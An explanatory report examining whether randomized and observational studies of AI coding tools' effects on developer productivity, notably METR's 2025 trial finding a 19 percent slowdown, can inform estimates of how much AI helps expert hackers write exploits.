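# What trials of AI coding tools imply about how much AI helps expert hackers

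## Why use studies of programmers to estimate how much AI helps expert hackers?

AI uplift is how much access to AI changes what a person can do, or how fast they can do it, compared with the same person or a similar one working without it. Researchers have studied it in customer service, legal work, biology and, at some length, software development. In computer security, governments and AI companies want to know how much harm attackers could do with a given AI system, which depends partly on how much the system helps professional hackers.

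A risk assessment needs a number for how much AI helps expert hackers, and at present that number tends to come from judgement. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, collected estimates from nine security experts and from language models playing the part of additional experts. Experiments would be better evidence, but few have studied skilled attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people on hacking challenges, but set out to study attackers below expert level. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 players at a capture-the-flag contest, where players prove success by retrieving a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. It describes itself as the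 first empirical study of AI assistance in a live, onsite contest of this kind, which suggests how little research existed as of February 2026. Some of the evidence also stays private. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them. Six focused on biology, and the researchers expected three to remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons.

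Software developers are much easier to study than expert hackers because they are numerous, their work is legal, and they will let researchers time it. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks and found them slower with AI. METR (2026), the research group behind that trial, then collected data from about 800 more tasks by 57 developers. Anyone who needs a figure for expert hackers now will be tempted to use one from these studies.

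### The terms

In a randomized trial, people or tasks are assigned to AI by chance, so other differences between the two groups average out. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a hacking contest, NeuroGrid, in which 156 teams with AI agents (systems that plan, run tools and correct themselves over many steps) completed more of the challenges than 1,337 human-only teams. But the teams registered as one kind or the other rather than being assigned at random. If keener or better-equipped people were more likely to enter with AI, that explains some of the gap. The contest results alone cannot separate this selection effect from the effect of AI.

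"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some conflicting uses: a RAND paper applies the word to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to misuse by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. The word also suggests an improvement, so Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer. In this report, uplift can be negative. An uplift figure also needs a stated comparison. For example, the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is the advantage of a newer model over an older one, in a trial where both groups had AI.

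A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. Official definitions are broader. The CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of such flaws, includes configuration mistakes and unexpected interactions between systems (CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*), and the US standards agency also includes weaknesses in an organization's procedures (NIST's *vulnerability*). An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from the compiled instructions the machine runs, without the source code its programmers wrote. An expert here is someone who already does the task professionally without AI.

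### What an exploit writer does

Writing an exploit takes roughly four stages. The hacker first has to understand the program, by reading its source code if that is available and by reverse engineering it if not. In particular, they need to know how the program behaves in situations its developers never considered.

The hacker then searches for a flaw, with no way to know beforehand how long this will take or whether there is one to find. Discovering a previously unknown vulnerability can take expert analysts months of specialized research, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Many of the bugs found along the way have no security consequences.

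After finding a usable flaw, the exploit writer builds an exploit that uses it, which is the stage most like ordinary programming. The last stage is to make the exploit reliable. An exploit that worked once on one machine is still far from one that works every time on systems its author does not control. In practice, people return to earlier stages because a failure at the end often exposes a misunderstanding from the beginning.

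Writing an exploit is also only one part of an attack. The standard model that Rodriguez and colleagues adopt divides an attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to achieving the attacker's goal, and exploitation is the fourth. Halving the time it takes to write an exploit therefore shortens the whole attack by less than half.

### Faster, newly possible, or more

AI can help a skilled person in three ways. They may do the same task in less time, manage a task they couldn't do before, or complete more tasks in a year, including some they would previously have skipped. People often use one word for all three effects, but a figure for one is a poor estimate of the others.

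Rodriguez and colleagues make one of the necessary distinctions, between capability uplift, where AI improves skills and so enables more actors to launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, where AI makes attacks faster and lets attackers run them at greater scale. Their definition of throughput still combines speed with volume.

Results on RAND's challenges are an example of a change in capability. In the 2025 trial, participants almost never solved the harder ones, even with AI chatbots and eight hours. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents available in April 2026 on the same challenges, using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The agents solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. This change can't be expressed as a speed-up, because there is no earlier completion time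 to divide by. The equivalent for an expert would be succeeding against a target they would have given up on without AI.

The difference between speed and volume is easier to miss. In a May note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for pull requests but doesn't speed up documents. The same workload now takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33 percent. Suppose the engineer uses the two spare hours to write four more pull requests. The new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the gain measured on it is 50 percent. Under the note's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value is between the two. The figures differ more when AI has a larger effect. In a second example, AI makes pull requests five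 times faster, and the gain is 67 percent on the old workload, 124 percent in value and 200 percent on the new workload.

Time savings can exceed the value gained because people move towards tasks that AI has made faster, including work that was not worth doing when it took longer. METR (2026), in a February note on coding transcripts, gives this as one reason why a tenfold time saving on the tasks people do with AI does not mean ten times the value. The same should hold for attackers, though this is an inference from developers. An exploit writer who uses AI to examine a hundred obscure programs that nobody would otherwise have examined could save an enormous amount of time on them but add little to the harm.

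A developer trial like that of Becker and colleagues measures one of the three, speed. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each, and the researchers compared the hours the tasks took. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, they could not inflate the result by choosing easier work or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues criticize other field experiments for having this problem, because they count lines of code, code submissions or pull requests. Those counts are closer to measuring volume, but AI can raise them without any more work getting done.

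This design leaves out any task the developers would never have put on the list. Even Peng and colleagues, who recorded how many programmers completed their task, calculated average times only for those who finished. The completion rate was 7 percentage points higher with AI, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The timed trials therefore provide evidence about speed on work that competent people could already do.

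### Time ratios and speed multiples

Two numbers express a change in speed. The time ratio is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it:

$$\text{time ratio} = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}$$

A time ratio below 1 means AI made people faster. The speed multiple is 1 divided by the time ratio, and it measures how much work people did per hour with AI relative to working without it. A time ratio of 0.5 is therefore a speed multiple of 2. Becker and colleagues report the time ratio minus one, as a percentage, so their 19 percent is a ratio of 1.19, which means AI made people slower.

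| Result as reported | Time ratio | Speed multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues: tasks take 19 percent longer | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Peng and colleagues: about 56 percent less time | 0.44 | 2.27 |
| METR's engineer, old tasks: +33 percent | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Aguirre and colleagues, novices: 2.2 times faster (not statistically significant) | 0.45 | 2.2 |

(The averages that Peng and colleagues recorded were 71.17 minutes with AI and 160.89 without, which gives a multiple of 2.26. The 2.27 comes from rounding the ratio to 0.44 first.)

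Writers use "percent faster" for both reductions in time and increases in speed. Peng and colleagues describe the same result as 55.8 percent faster, as a 55.8 percent reduction in completion time and as a 55.8 percent increase in productivity. The second description is right. If productivity means work per hour, it rose by about 126 percent, and a reader who took "55.8 percent faster" as a statement about rates would get a multiple of 1.56 instead of 2.26. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "speedup" and "slowdown" properly refer to rates, while they report changes in time. Minus signs can also confuse readers. METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%" for tasks that took 18 percent less time, which is a time ratio of 0.82 and a speed multiple of 1.22.

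Confusing time saved with increased speed does little harm when the effects are small, since taking 5 percent less time means doing 5.3 percent more work per hour. The confusion is serious when the effects are large, because cutting the time by 90 percent makes work ten times as fast, while cutting it by 95 percent makes it twenty times as fast.

### Two views of the substitution

One view is that trials of expert developers are the best guide because exploit writing is skilled programming. CERT/CC defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, and much of the daily work of writing one looks like other programming: reading difficult code, guessing how it behaves, writing something to test the guess, and finding out why it failed. The developers' experience also supports this view. Becker and colleagues observe that earlier studies tend to find larger gains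 from AI among less experienced workers. If that holds for hacking, a figure from novice hackers would overstate how much AI helps experts, and veteran developers might be a closer match despite doing a different job. There is also no obviously better number to use, and even Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact estimates for decisions.

The opposing view is that software development and exploit writing differ so much that studies of developers provide little evidence about hackers. The developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues had worked on their projects for five years on average. Their tasks took about two hours each, and a reviewer usually had to accept the result. An exploit writer often starts with an unfamiliar program, may not have the source code, and can search for months without finding anything. The exploit also doesn't have to satisfy a reviewer. *Principles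 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and tool, not about the effects of AI in general. Becker and colleagues say that many of the likely causes of the slowdown they found were specific to the setting.

Some differences between programming and hacking may make AI more useful to hackers. Someone new to a program might gain more from a tool that explains it than its maintainer of five years would, and a result that plainly works or fails leaves less to polish afterwards. These are inferences from how the jobs differ, and the developer trials did not test them. If they are right, rejecting the comparison with programmers is not reassuring, because it widens the range of plausible figures in both directions. A sceptic of the comparison would have no more reason to expect AI to slow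 expert hackers down by 19 percent than to expect their gains to stop at a multiple of 2.27.

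## What did the studies that found AI speeds up programmers measure?

The multiple of 2.26 comes from an experiment that Peng and colleagues ran in May and June 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT. Participants used GitHub Copilot, which was then a form of autocomplete that suggested the next lines of code as the programmer typed. Programmers now hand whole tasks to agents, so the effect sizes measured in the studies from 2022 to 2024 are out of date, but researchers still use the same methods. They either give everyone the same task and time them, or count what people produce at their normal jobs. These two methods can give very different impressions of the same tool.

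### Timing a fixed task

Peng and colleagues asked freelancers to each write a toy web server in JavaScript. It had to read the text of a request and return the right text, but it didn't have to handle network traffic. They randomly assigned 45 people to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it. They timed each participant from creating a copy of the project to first passing twelve automatic tests, which participants could read in advance. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

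Thirty-five people in each group finished. The 56 percent reduction in time has a 95 percent confidence interval from 21 to 89 percent, which is equivalent to working from about 1.3 to about 9 times as fast. The trial is therefore good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but the size of the speedup remains very uncertain.

Becker and colleagues object that artificial tasks like this one tend to resemble the material a model learned from. A simple web server is a standard exercise, and Copilot's developers trained it on public code, which presumably contains many examples. A tool can do well on such a task by reproducing something close to a known solution, so its success is weak evidence about problems with no published solution. The exercise was also small and fully specified, so nobody had to understand a large existing program or decide what to build.

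Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, started from the web-server exercise but wanted a task closer to an engineer's ordinary work. They randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to work with or without three in-house AI features for writing and editing code. The engineers received ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that recorded messages from a fictional product, then update the tests and get them to pass.

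Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16 percent less than the 114 minutes for those without it. The usually quoted figure of 21 percent comes from a statistical model that adjusts for seniority, daily hours of coding and how widely each engineer already used AI. Its confidence interval runs from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more, so the adjusted effect is not statistically significant, although the difference was significant in a simpler test without the adjustments.

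Taking the 21 percent at face value, the time ratio is 0.79 and the speed multiple 1.27, a long way below the Copilot result. Paradis and colleagues think the main reason is the people: freelancers with very mixed experience in one trial, full-time Google engineers in the other. The task seems at least as good a candidate, since theirs required people to find their way around existing code and company infrastructure. But people, task and tool all changed at once, and comparing the two trials cannot separate them. (In both cases, too, employees were evaluating their employer's product, which Paradis and colleagues acknowledge as a risk.)

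### Counting output on the job

A timed exercise leaves out most of what a developer does in a week. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed three randomized trials of Copilot that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run on their own staff. The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt the tool, and shared the data afterwards. Microsoft and Accenture chose at random who got access. The manufacturer gave everyone access within weeks, but in random order. Across the 4,867 developers in the three trials, using Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 26 percent.

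The argument for this kind of trial is that nobody picks tasks to suit the tool. The developers did their regular jobs for months, including work that autocomplete doesn't help with, and Cui and colleagues consider this a strong reason to apply the result elsewhere. They expected a smaller effect than in the laboratory because Copilot is poorly suited to some coding and coding is only part of the job. They also defend pull requests as a unit of work, arguing that a company's norms keep their size fairly stable and that a colleague normally reviews the code before it joins the product.

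The 26 percent needs some care, though, because it is an effect on developers who took up the tool, and many didn't. At Microsoft only 8.5 percent of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminder emails to reach 42.5 percent. Comparing everyone with access to everyone without it would dilute the effect, while comparing users with non-users would bring in a selection effect. The researchers therefore used a method called instrumental variables, which in its simplest form is a division:

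$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{difference in output between the groups}}{\text{difference in the share who use the tool}}$$

In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, access to Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 3.9 percent. On average, the share of developers using Copilot was only about 18 percentage points higher among those with access than among those without. Dividing the 3.9 percent by that difference gives an estimated effect of 22 percent for users. The division is valid if access changes output only through use, and it also magnifies the noise. Neither the 3.9 percent nor the 22 percent estimate is distinguishable from zero.

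The headline estimate gains precision by using more of the data, but even with thousands of participants it remains imprecise. Its standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 6 to 46 percent. The separate estimates were 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 at Accenture and 54 at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs that affected 42 percent of the participants. That trial's estimate, which was very noisy, was 39 percent *fewer* pull requests, and including it lowers the combined figure to 21 percent.

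Becker and colleagues argue that output counts can rise without more getting done, and Cui and colleagues also found some signs of this at one company, Accenture. Measured by how often developers compiled their code, output there rose 92 percent with Copilot, but the share of successful attempts fell by 17 percent. One explanation Cui and colleagues consider is that developers were accepting suggestions and compiling them to see whether they worked. At Microsoft the success rate barely moved and reviewers approved a larger share of the code, so the problem may not be general.

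Lines of code are easier still to inflate, since a longer program may do no more than a shorter one. Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, used them to measure output at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company that gave its own coding model to 335 programmers in two departments in September 2023. The researchers matched these people with similar programmers among 884 in other departments and found that the model raised output by 55 percent. They call this a field experiment, but the company did not choose at random which individuals got the model. If the two departments happened to be busier than the others that autumn, some of the measured increase would be due to the extra work rather than the model.

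That 55 percent measures something different from the Copilot experiment's 56 percent, though Gambacorta and colleagues describe the two results as qualitatively similar. Finishing a task in 56 percent less time means working 2.26 times as fast, while writing 55 percent more lines means producing 1.55 times as many lines. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that when researchers in those years extended the Copilot experiment to broader populations, every result was lower.

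### Did less experienced developers gain more?

Three of the early studies suggest that less experienced programmers gain more from AI. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among people with fewer years of professional coding, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Cui and colleagues estimated that Microsoft developers with below-median time at the company increased their output by 27 to 39 percent, depending on the measure, compared with 8 to 13 percent for the others. Those differences were not statistically significant either. Developers who had been at the company longer were also more likely to try Copilot and then stop using it, which would lower their average gain.

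At Ant Group the gain was 67 percent for junior programmers and statistically indistinguishable from zero for senior ones, meaning those with more than one year of experience. Programmers with over five years' experience asked the model for help about half as often as those with under two, but programmers at all levels accepted its suggestions at about the same rate. Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that the seniors gained less because they used the model less, not because it was less useful to them.

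Other evidence is inconclusive or suggests the opposite. Paradis and colleagues had predicted that senior engineers would gain more, and their estimate was in that direction, but it was too weak (p = 0.71) to count as evidence. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research on 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 developers. It found that less experienced developers used AI most, but experienced developers got the productivity gains.

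The common belief that AI mainly helps beginners therefore has weaker support in programming than people assume, and so does any forecast for expert hackers that relies on it. The people these studies compared, such as somebody in their second year of work or with four years at Microsoft, may also be nothing like a specialist working on the kind of program they know best. And if the Ant Group explanation is right, part of the gap between juniors and seniors reflects a choice about using the tool. An expert attacker might not make the same choice once a tool was good enough to be worth the trouble, though this is an inference, not a finding.

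### More code, but how much more software?

Whether output counts are a useful measure matters more now that agents write entire pull requests. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer had gone from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

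Developers in this study chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so it was not a randomized trial. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Most of that gain built up with continued use, and output rose only about 12 percent when someone first adopted the tools. Stricter methods give a considerably smaller average effect of adoption, which in one case is not statistically significant. Unlike at Ant Group, the effect did not clearly vary with engineers' seniority.

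An announced target can lead people to split their work into smaller pieces, so He and colleagues checked for that. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the additional ones contained proportionally more features and bug fixes. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. These results are decent evidence against simple gaming of the target, but weaker evidence about quality, because people were also checking the code less carefully and may have missed mistakes they would otherwise have undone. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 percent. He and colleagues say that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

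*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gets closer to that question by measuring activity at successive stages, from lines of code to releases, meaning versions packaged for others to use. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects. This study was not randomized either. The researchers matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people whose AI use they couldn't detect.

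| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting autocomplete and agents (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The same tools therefore appear to bring a seventeenfold improvement or a 30 percent one, depending on which stage of the work is measured. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. Part of the decline may also come from agents' tendency to write wordier code, which inflates the early measures. Even releases may overstate the benefit. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

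These multiples deserve less trust than their neat pattern suggests. They add the effect on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to the effects on people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers went through the whole change. People also tend to adopt tools when they are about to get busy. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool with no AI in it, and found that commits rose 23 percent in the long run. That is far too small to explain a 180 percent rise in commits, but it is substantial compared with a 30 percent rise in releases, although Docker's effect on releases would be the fairer comparison there.

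Demirer and colleagues also point to agreement with the earlier company trials, citing their estimate that autocomplete alone raised commits by 36 percent. But the 26 percent from those trials was for pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues find an 11 percent increase in those. For commits, the trials found 14 percent. The trials are noisy enough that the two studies don't flatly contradict each other, but their results don't match closely.

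### What the same outcomes would mean for exploits

None of these researchers applies their measures to hacking, so what follows is inference. The closest hacking equivalent to the web-server experiment is a training exercise or capture-the-flag challenge. Someone has designed the problem to be solvable, success means finding a hidden string instead of passing twelve tests, and a model may have learned from published solutions to similar problems. The time saved is evidence about problems of that type. The Google task is like a better exercise, in which the hacker must first understand an unfamiliar program, but unlike with a real target, the designers know that a solution exists.

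Commits and pull requests correspond to attempts in exploit work, such as programs examined, suspected flaws written up, and draft exploits tried. AI could multiply these very quickly, and the number would be easy to collect and impressive to report. But the number of working exploits also depends on the success rate. If an expert makes 2.8 times as many attempts and the success rate stays the same, they get 2.8 times as many working exploits. If the success rate falls by a little more than half, because the extra attempts go to poorer leads or the expert has less time to check each one, they get 1.3 times as many. The developer figures for commits and releases have the same ratio, but they come from different subsets of people, and there is no particular reason to expect that ratio in exploit work.

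A risk assessment needs a count of working exploits, and the closest measure in the developer studies is the number of software releases. Exploits are in one respect easier to count honestly than releases, because an exploit either produces its effect or doesn't, and longer code doesn't raise the count. But the count can still include working exploits for programs that hardly anyone runs, just as a count of releases can include unused apps.

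## Why did experienced developers work slower with AI in METR's 2025 trial?

Like the web-server experiment, METR's trial timed people, but on work they had already planned for their own projects. Becker and colleagues recruited experienced developers because few studies had looked at experts.

### The people, the projects and the tasks

METR looked for participants through professional networks, online forums and direct messages to active contributors to popular projects. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey, and about 20 of them had both the time and a long enough record on their project. Not all of those finished. Becker and colleagues excluded three developers' work, two because their projects had paused development and one for widespread cheating. The 16 who remained had typically worked as software engineers for more than ten years. They had worked on the project they brought to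 the trial for about five years and had made an average of 1,500 commits to it.

The open-source projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and a compiler for the Haskell programming language. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, but one project of 8 million lines raised the average considerably, and ten of the fourteen had fewer than a million.

Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and code to tidy. METR asked them to split any task that would take more than two hours. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI before a coin flip decided whether they could use it. One task was to fix a text-processing tool that returned a separate sentence for every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!". The developer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it, was assigned to work without it, and finished in 24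 minutes.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that could search the project, edit files and run commands. They mainly used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, developers could use search engines but no AI tools, including AI autocomplete. They reported how long they actively worked before and after the project's usual review, excluding any days spent waiting for a reviewer. METR paid them $150 an hour.

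### From 34 percent to 19 percent

The raw averages make AI look worse than the published result does. Tasks with AI allowed took 34 percent longer on average than tasks without it. The 19 percent comes from a regression, a method that here estimates the effect of AI while adjusting for how hard the tasks were:

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{AI} + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

In this equation, $T$ is the time a task took, $\text{AI}$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affected the time. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so going from 30 minutes to an hour counts the same as going from two hours to four. The time ratio is $e^{\beta}$, so a $\beta$ of about 0.17 gives a ratio of 1.19.

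The developers' time forecasts serve as a measure of task difficulty. They correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so adjusting for them removes a lot of noise. The coin flip could not influence the forecasts because developers made them beforehand.

By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues say this is why the regression shows a smaller slowdown. It is probably not the whole reason, since a 9 percent difference in difficulty would only reduce the slowdown from 34 percent to about 22. The regression's use of logarithms may account for the rest, because a few very long tasks affect an average of times much more than an average of logarithms.

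Some tasks took much longer than expected. The maintainer of jsdom, a program that imitates most of a web browser, spent over four hours with AI on a performance problem that was supposed to take 30 minutes. A batch of tests, also with AI, took more than four hours instead of one. The developer later wondered whether the study had been unlucky with such tasks, but had also overestimated how long some tasks would take without AI and underestimated others. The developer concluded that the average across all participants was more trustworthy than any interpretation of individual cases.

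The regression also assumes that the time tasks take is equally unpredictable with and without AI. If AI usually saved a little time but occasionally wasted an afternoon, the estimated 19 percent slowdown would understate its effect on total working hours. Becker and colleagues report finding no such difference in predictability in their data.

METR reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent more time with AI, or 0.98 to 0.72 times the speed without it. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from almost no effect to a severe slowdown. It is hard to reconcile with a gain in this setting as large as the one Google's engineers seemed to get.

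The most obvious objection to the trial is that 16 developers is a small sample. The usual reply is that the trial randomly assigned 246 tasks, not people. That reply works well for estimating how AI affected these 16 developers, but less well for estimating how it would affect others like them. Becker and colleagues calculated the confidence interval in several ways. Allowing for similarities among one developer's tasks made little difference, while a method that also simulated drawing a different set of developers gave a somewhat wider interval. The lower end is at 2 percent, so the interval would not have to widen much to include zero.

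METR (2025) acknowledged in a post about how it had presented the trial that the slowdown was less statistically robust than the finding that developers overestimated AI's help. It considered putting the overestimate in the headline instead, but decided against it because it was confident that the slowdown was a real effect within the study.

Results for individual developers are much less reliable. Three quarters of them were slower with AI, but each contributed only 2 to 28 tasks, so any one developer's result could easily be due to chance.

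### Where the time went

Developers recorded their screens as they worked. METR had people watch 143 hours of the video, 29 percent of all the working time, and label what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. After discarding recordings that were faulty, showed cheating or did not match the reported times, METR had 74 tasks to compare, 44 of them with AI allowed.

With AI, developers spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or searching for information, and larger shares prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more. Waiting took about 4 percent of the time on AI-allowed tasks, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent. A 19 percent slowdown means that about 16 percent of the time on an AI-allowed task is extra. Neither waiting nor reviewing alone could account for all of that, even before subtracting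 whatever time the AI saved.

Some of the idle time probably began as waiting for the AI. One developer admitted to going on Twitter while it worked. Another said such breaks tended to last much longer than the AI needed, though this happened mostly outside the study.

However, the recordings are not a representative sample of the work. The people labelling them started with the shorter ones so they could label more, and many developers did not bother to record small changes after a review. The shares may differ on long tasks, where developers can lose more time on an approach that fails.

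Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the suggestions Cursor generated. They also spent time on the ones they rejected, because they had to ask for each one, wait for it and read enough of it to see that it was wrong. Sometimes they then tried a different prompt, and sometimes they gave up. One developer lost at least an hour this way before undoing everything and writing the code by hand.

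### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown and found evidence that five did. They call this analysis speculative and warn that they had too little data to test many subgroups reliably. They also don't estimate how much each factor contributed to the 19 percent slowdown.

The first factor is over-optimism. Developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped using it, and there should have been no slowdown overall. But before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by a fifth or more, and afterwards they believed it had. Their over-optimism explains why they kept using the AI, though not why it slowed their work.

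Familiarity with the work was another likely cause. For the second half of the tasks, developers had rated in advance how experienced they were with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory, which the researchers consider moderate evidence that familiarity contributed to the slowdown. One developer thought AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when a developer saves a change). Another said of maintaining a specialised part of a project that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." The AI need not have performed any worse for the second developer, who was much faster without it.

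The evidence for the third cause, the size and complexity of the projects, is weaker and comes largely from developers' comments. One developer said that the AI introduced as many errors as it fixed during a big reorganisation of code. Another watched the tool change unrelated parts of a long file. Becker and colleagues also point out that AI helped people in earlier trials, who worked on small, new programs, but those trials also differed in their participants and tools.

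Unreliable output is better documented, because the low acceptance rate comes from Cursor's records rather than from anyone's memory. The suggestions that developers kept also needed work. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, all said they had to modify it, and over half said they often had to make major changes. Stricter standards mean the same output needs more work. A developer writing a throwaway program might have accepted code that these developers rewrote because it broke their project's conventions.

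The last cause is unwritten knowledge that people on the project had and the AI lacked. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place. The researchers suspect that large, old projects depend more on this kind of knowledge, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of project size and the developers' years of experience on the project.

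Some of the context the AI missed was written down. When the jsdom maintainer asked it for large numbers of tests, it did not follow conventions that were clear from the tests in neighbouring folders. It also tended to write web features from outdated knowledge of the standards instead of following the current text. At least in these cases, better documentation might not have helped, but a more capable model or a better way of giving it the documents might have.

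### Could the experiment itself have caused the slowdown?

Developers reported their own times, which would be a problem if they tracked time less carefully when using AI. But on the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was about the same whether measured by video length (25 percent) or by the developers' own figures (24 percent). Becker and colleagues also repeated the analysis on several subsets of the data.

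| Data used | Extra time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| All tasks (main estimate) | 19% |
| Without 25 early tasks randomized by a different method | 20% |
| Only developers who left no assigned task unfinished by accident | 21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |

About one task in ten had not been through review by the end of the study, so the researchers had to estimate how long changes after review would have taken. They tested the result by adding an hour to these tasks in one group and nothing in the other. This was an extreme assumption, since for reviewed tasks these changes averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. The slowdown was still 14 percent or 23 percent, depending on which group got the hour.

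These checks deal fairly well with errors in measuring time, and the comparison of editors makes it unlikely that people were slow just because Cursor was unfamiliar. Cheating was rare among those who stayed in the trial. AI appeared in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where the rules forbade it. Not every subset showed a slowdown close to 19 percent. Developers who finished all the tasks they had to do without AI, whether or not they finished the tasks that allowed it, were 42 percent slower with AI. That result is probably noise, which is a good reason not to read much into any of the subgroup results, including those on familiarity.

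The effect of task order is harder to check. Developers knew which tasks allowed AI before they chose what to do first. If they did the tasks without AI while fresh and left the AI tasks for the evening, tiredness would make the AI tasks take longer. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers could not observe every developer's whole working day and do not rule it out.

Hourly pay is a less convincing explanation. It may have given developers a reason to work slowly, but it applied equally to tasks with and without AI, so it could explain the slowdown only if it made them dawdle more when they had AI. Becker and colleagues paid by the hour because paying per task might have encouraged developers to cut corners or split their work into smaller pieces.

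Developers may have done more work on each task when they had AI. Defining the tasks in advance limits this, but a description like "improve the error messages" leaves some freedom. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47 percent more code relative to how long the task was forecast to take, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). One developer said some tedious changes seemed worth making only because AI could make them. If that was common, part of the slowdown was time spent on extra work. But the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the rest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

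The experiment was also not blind, since the developers knew whether they were using AI. Several said that being in a study led them to use it more than was sensible. Those who reported experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible had a larger estimated slowdown than those who reported using it normally, but the difference was not clear enough to establish whether overuse contributed to the slowdown.

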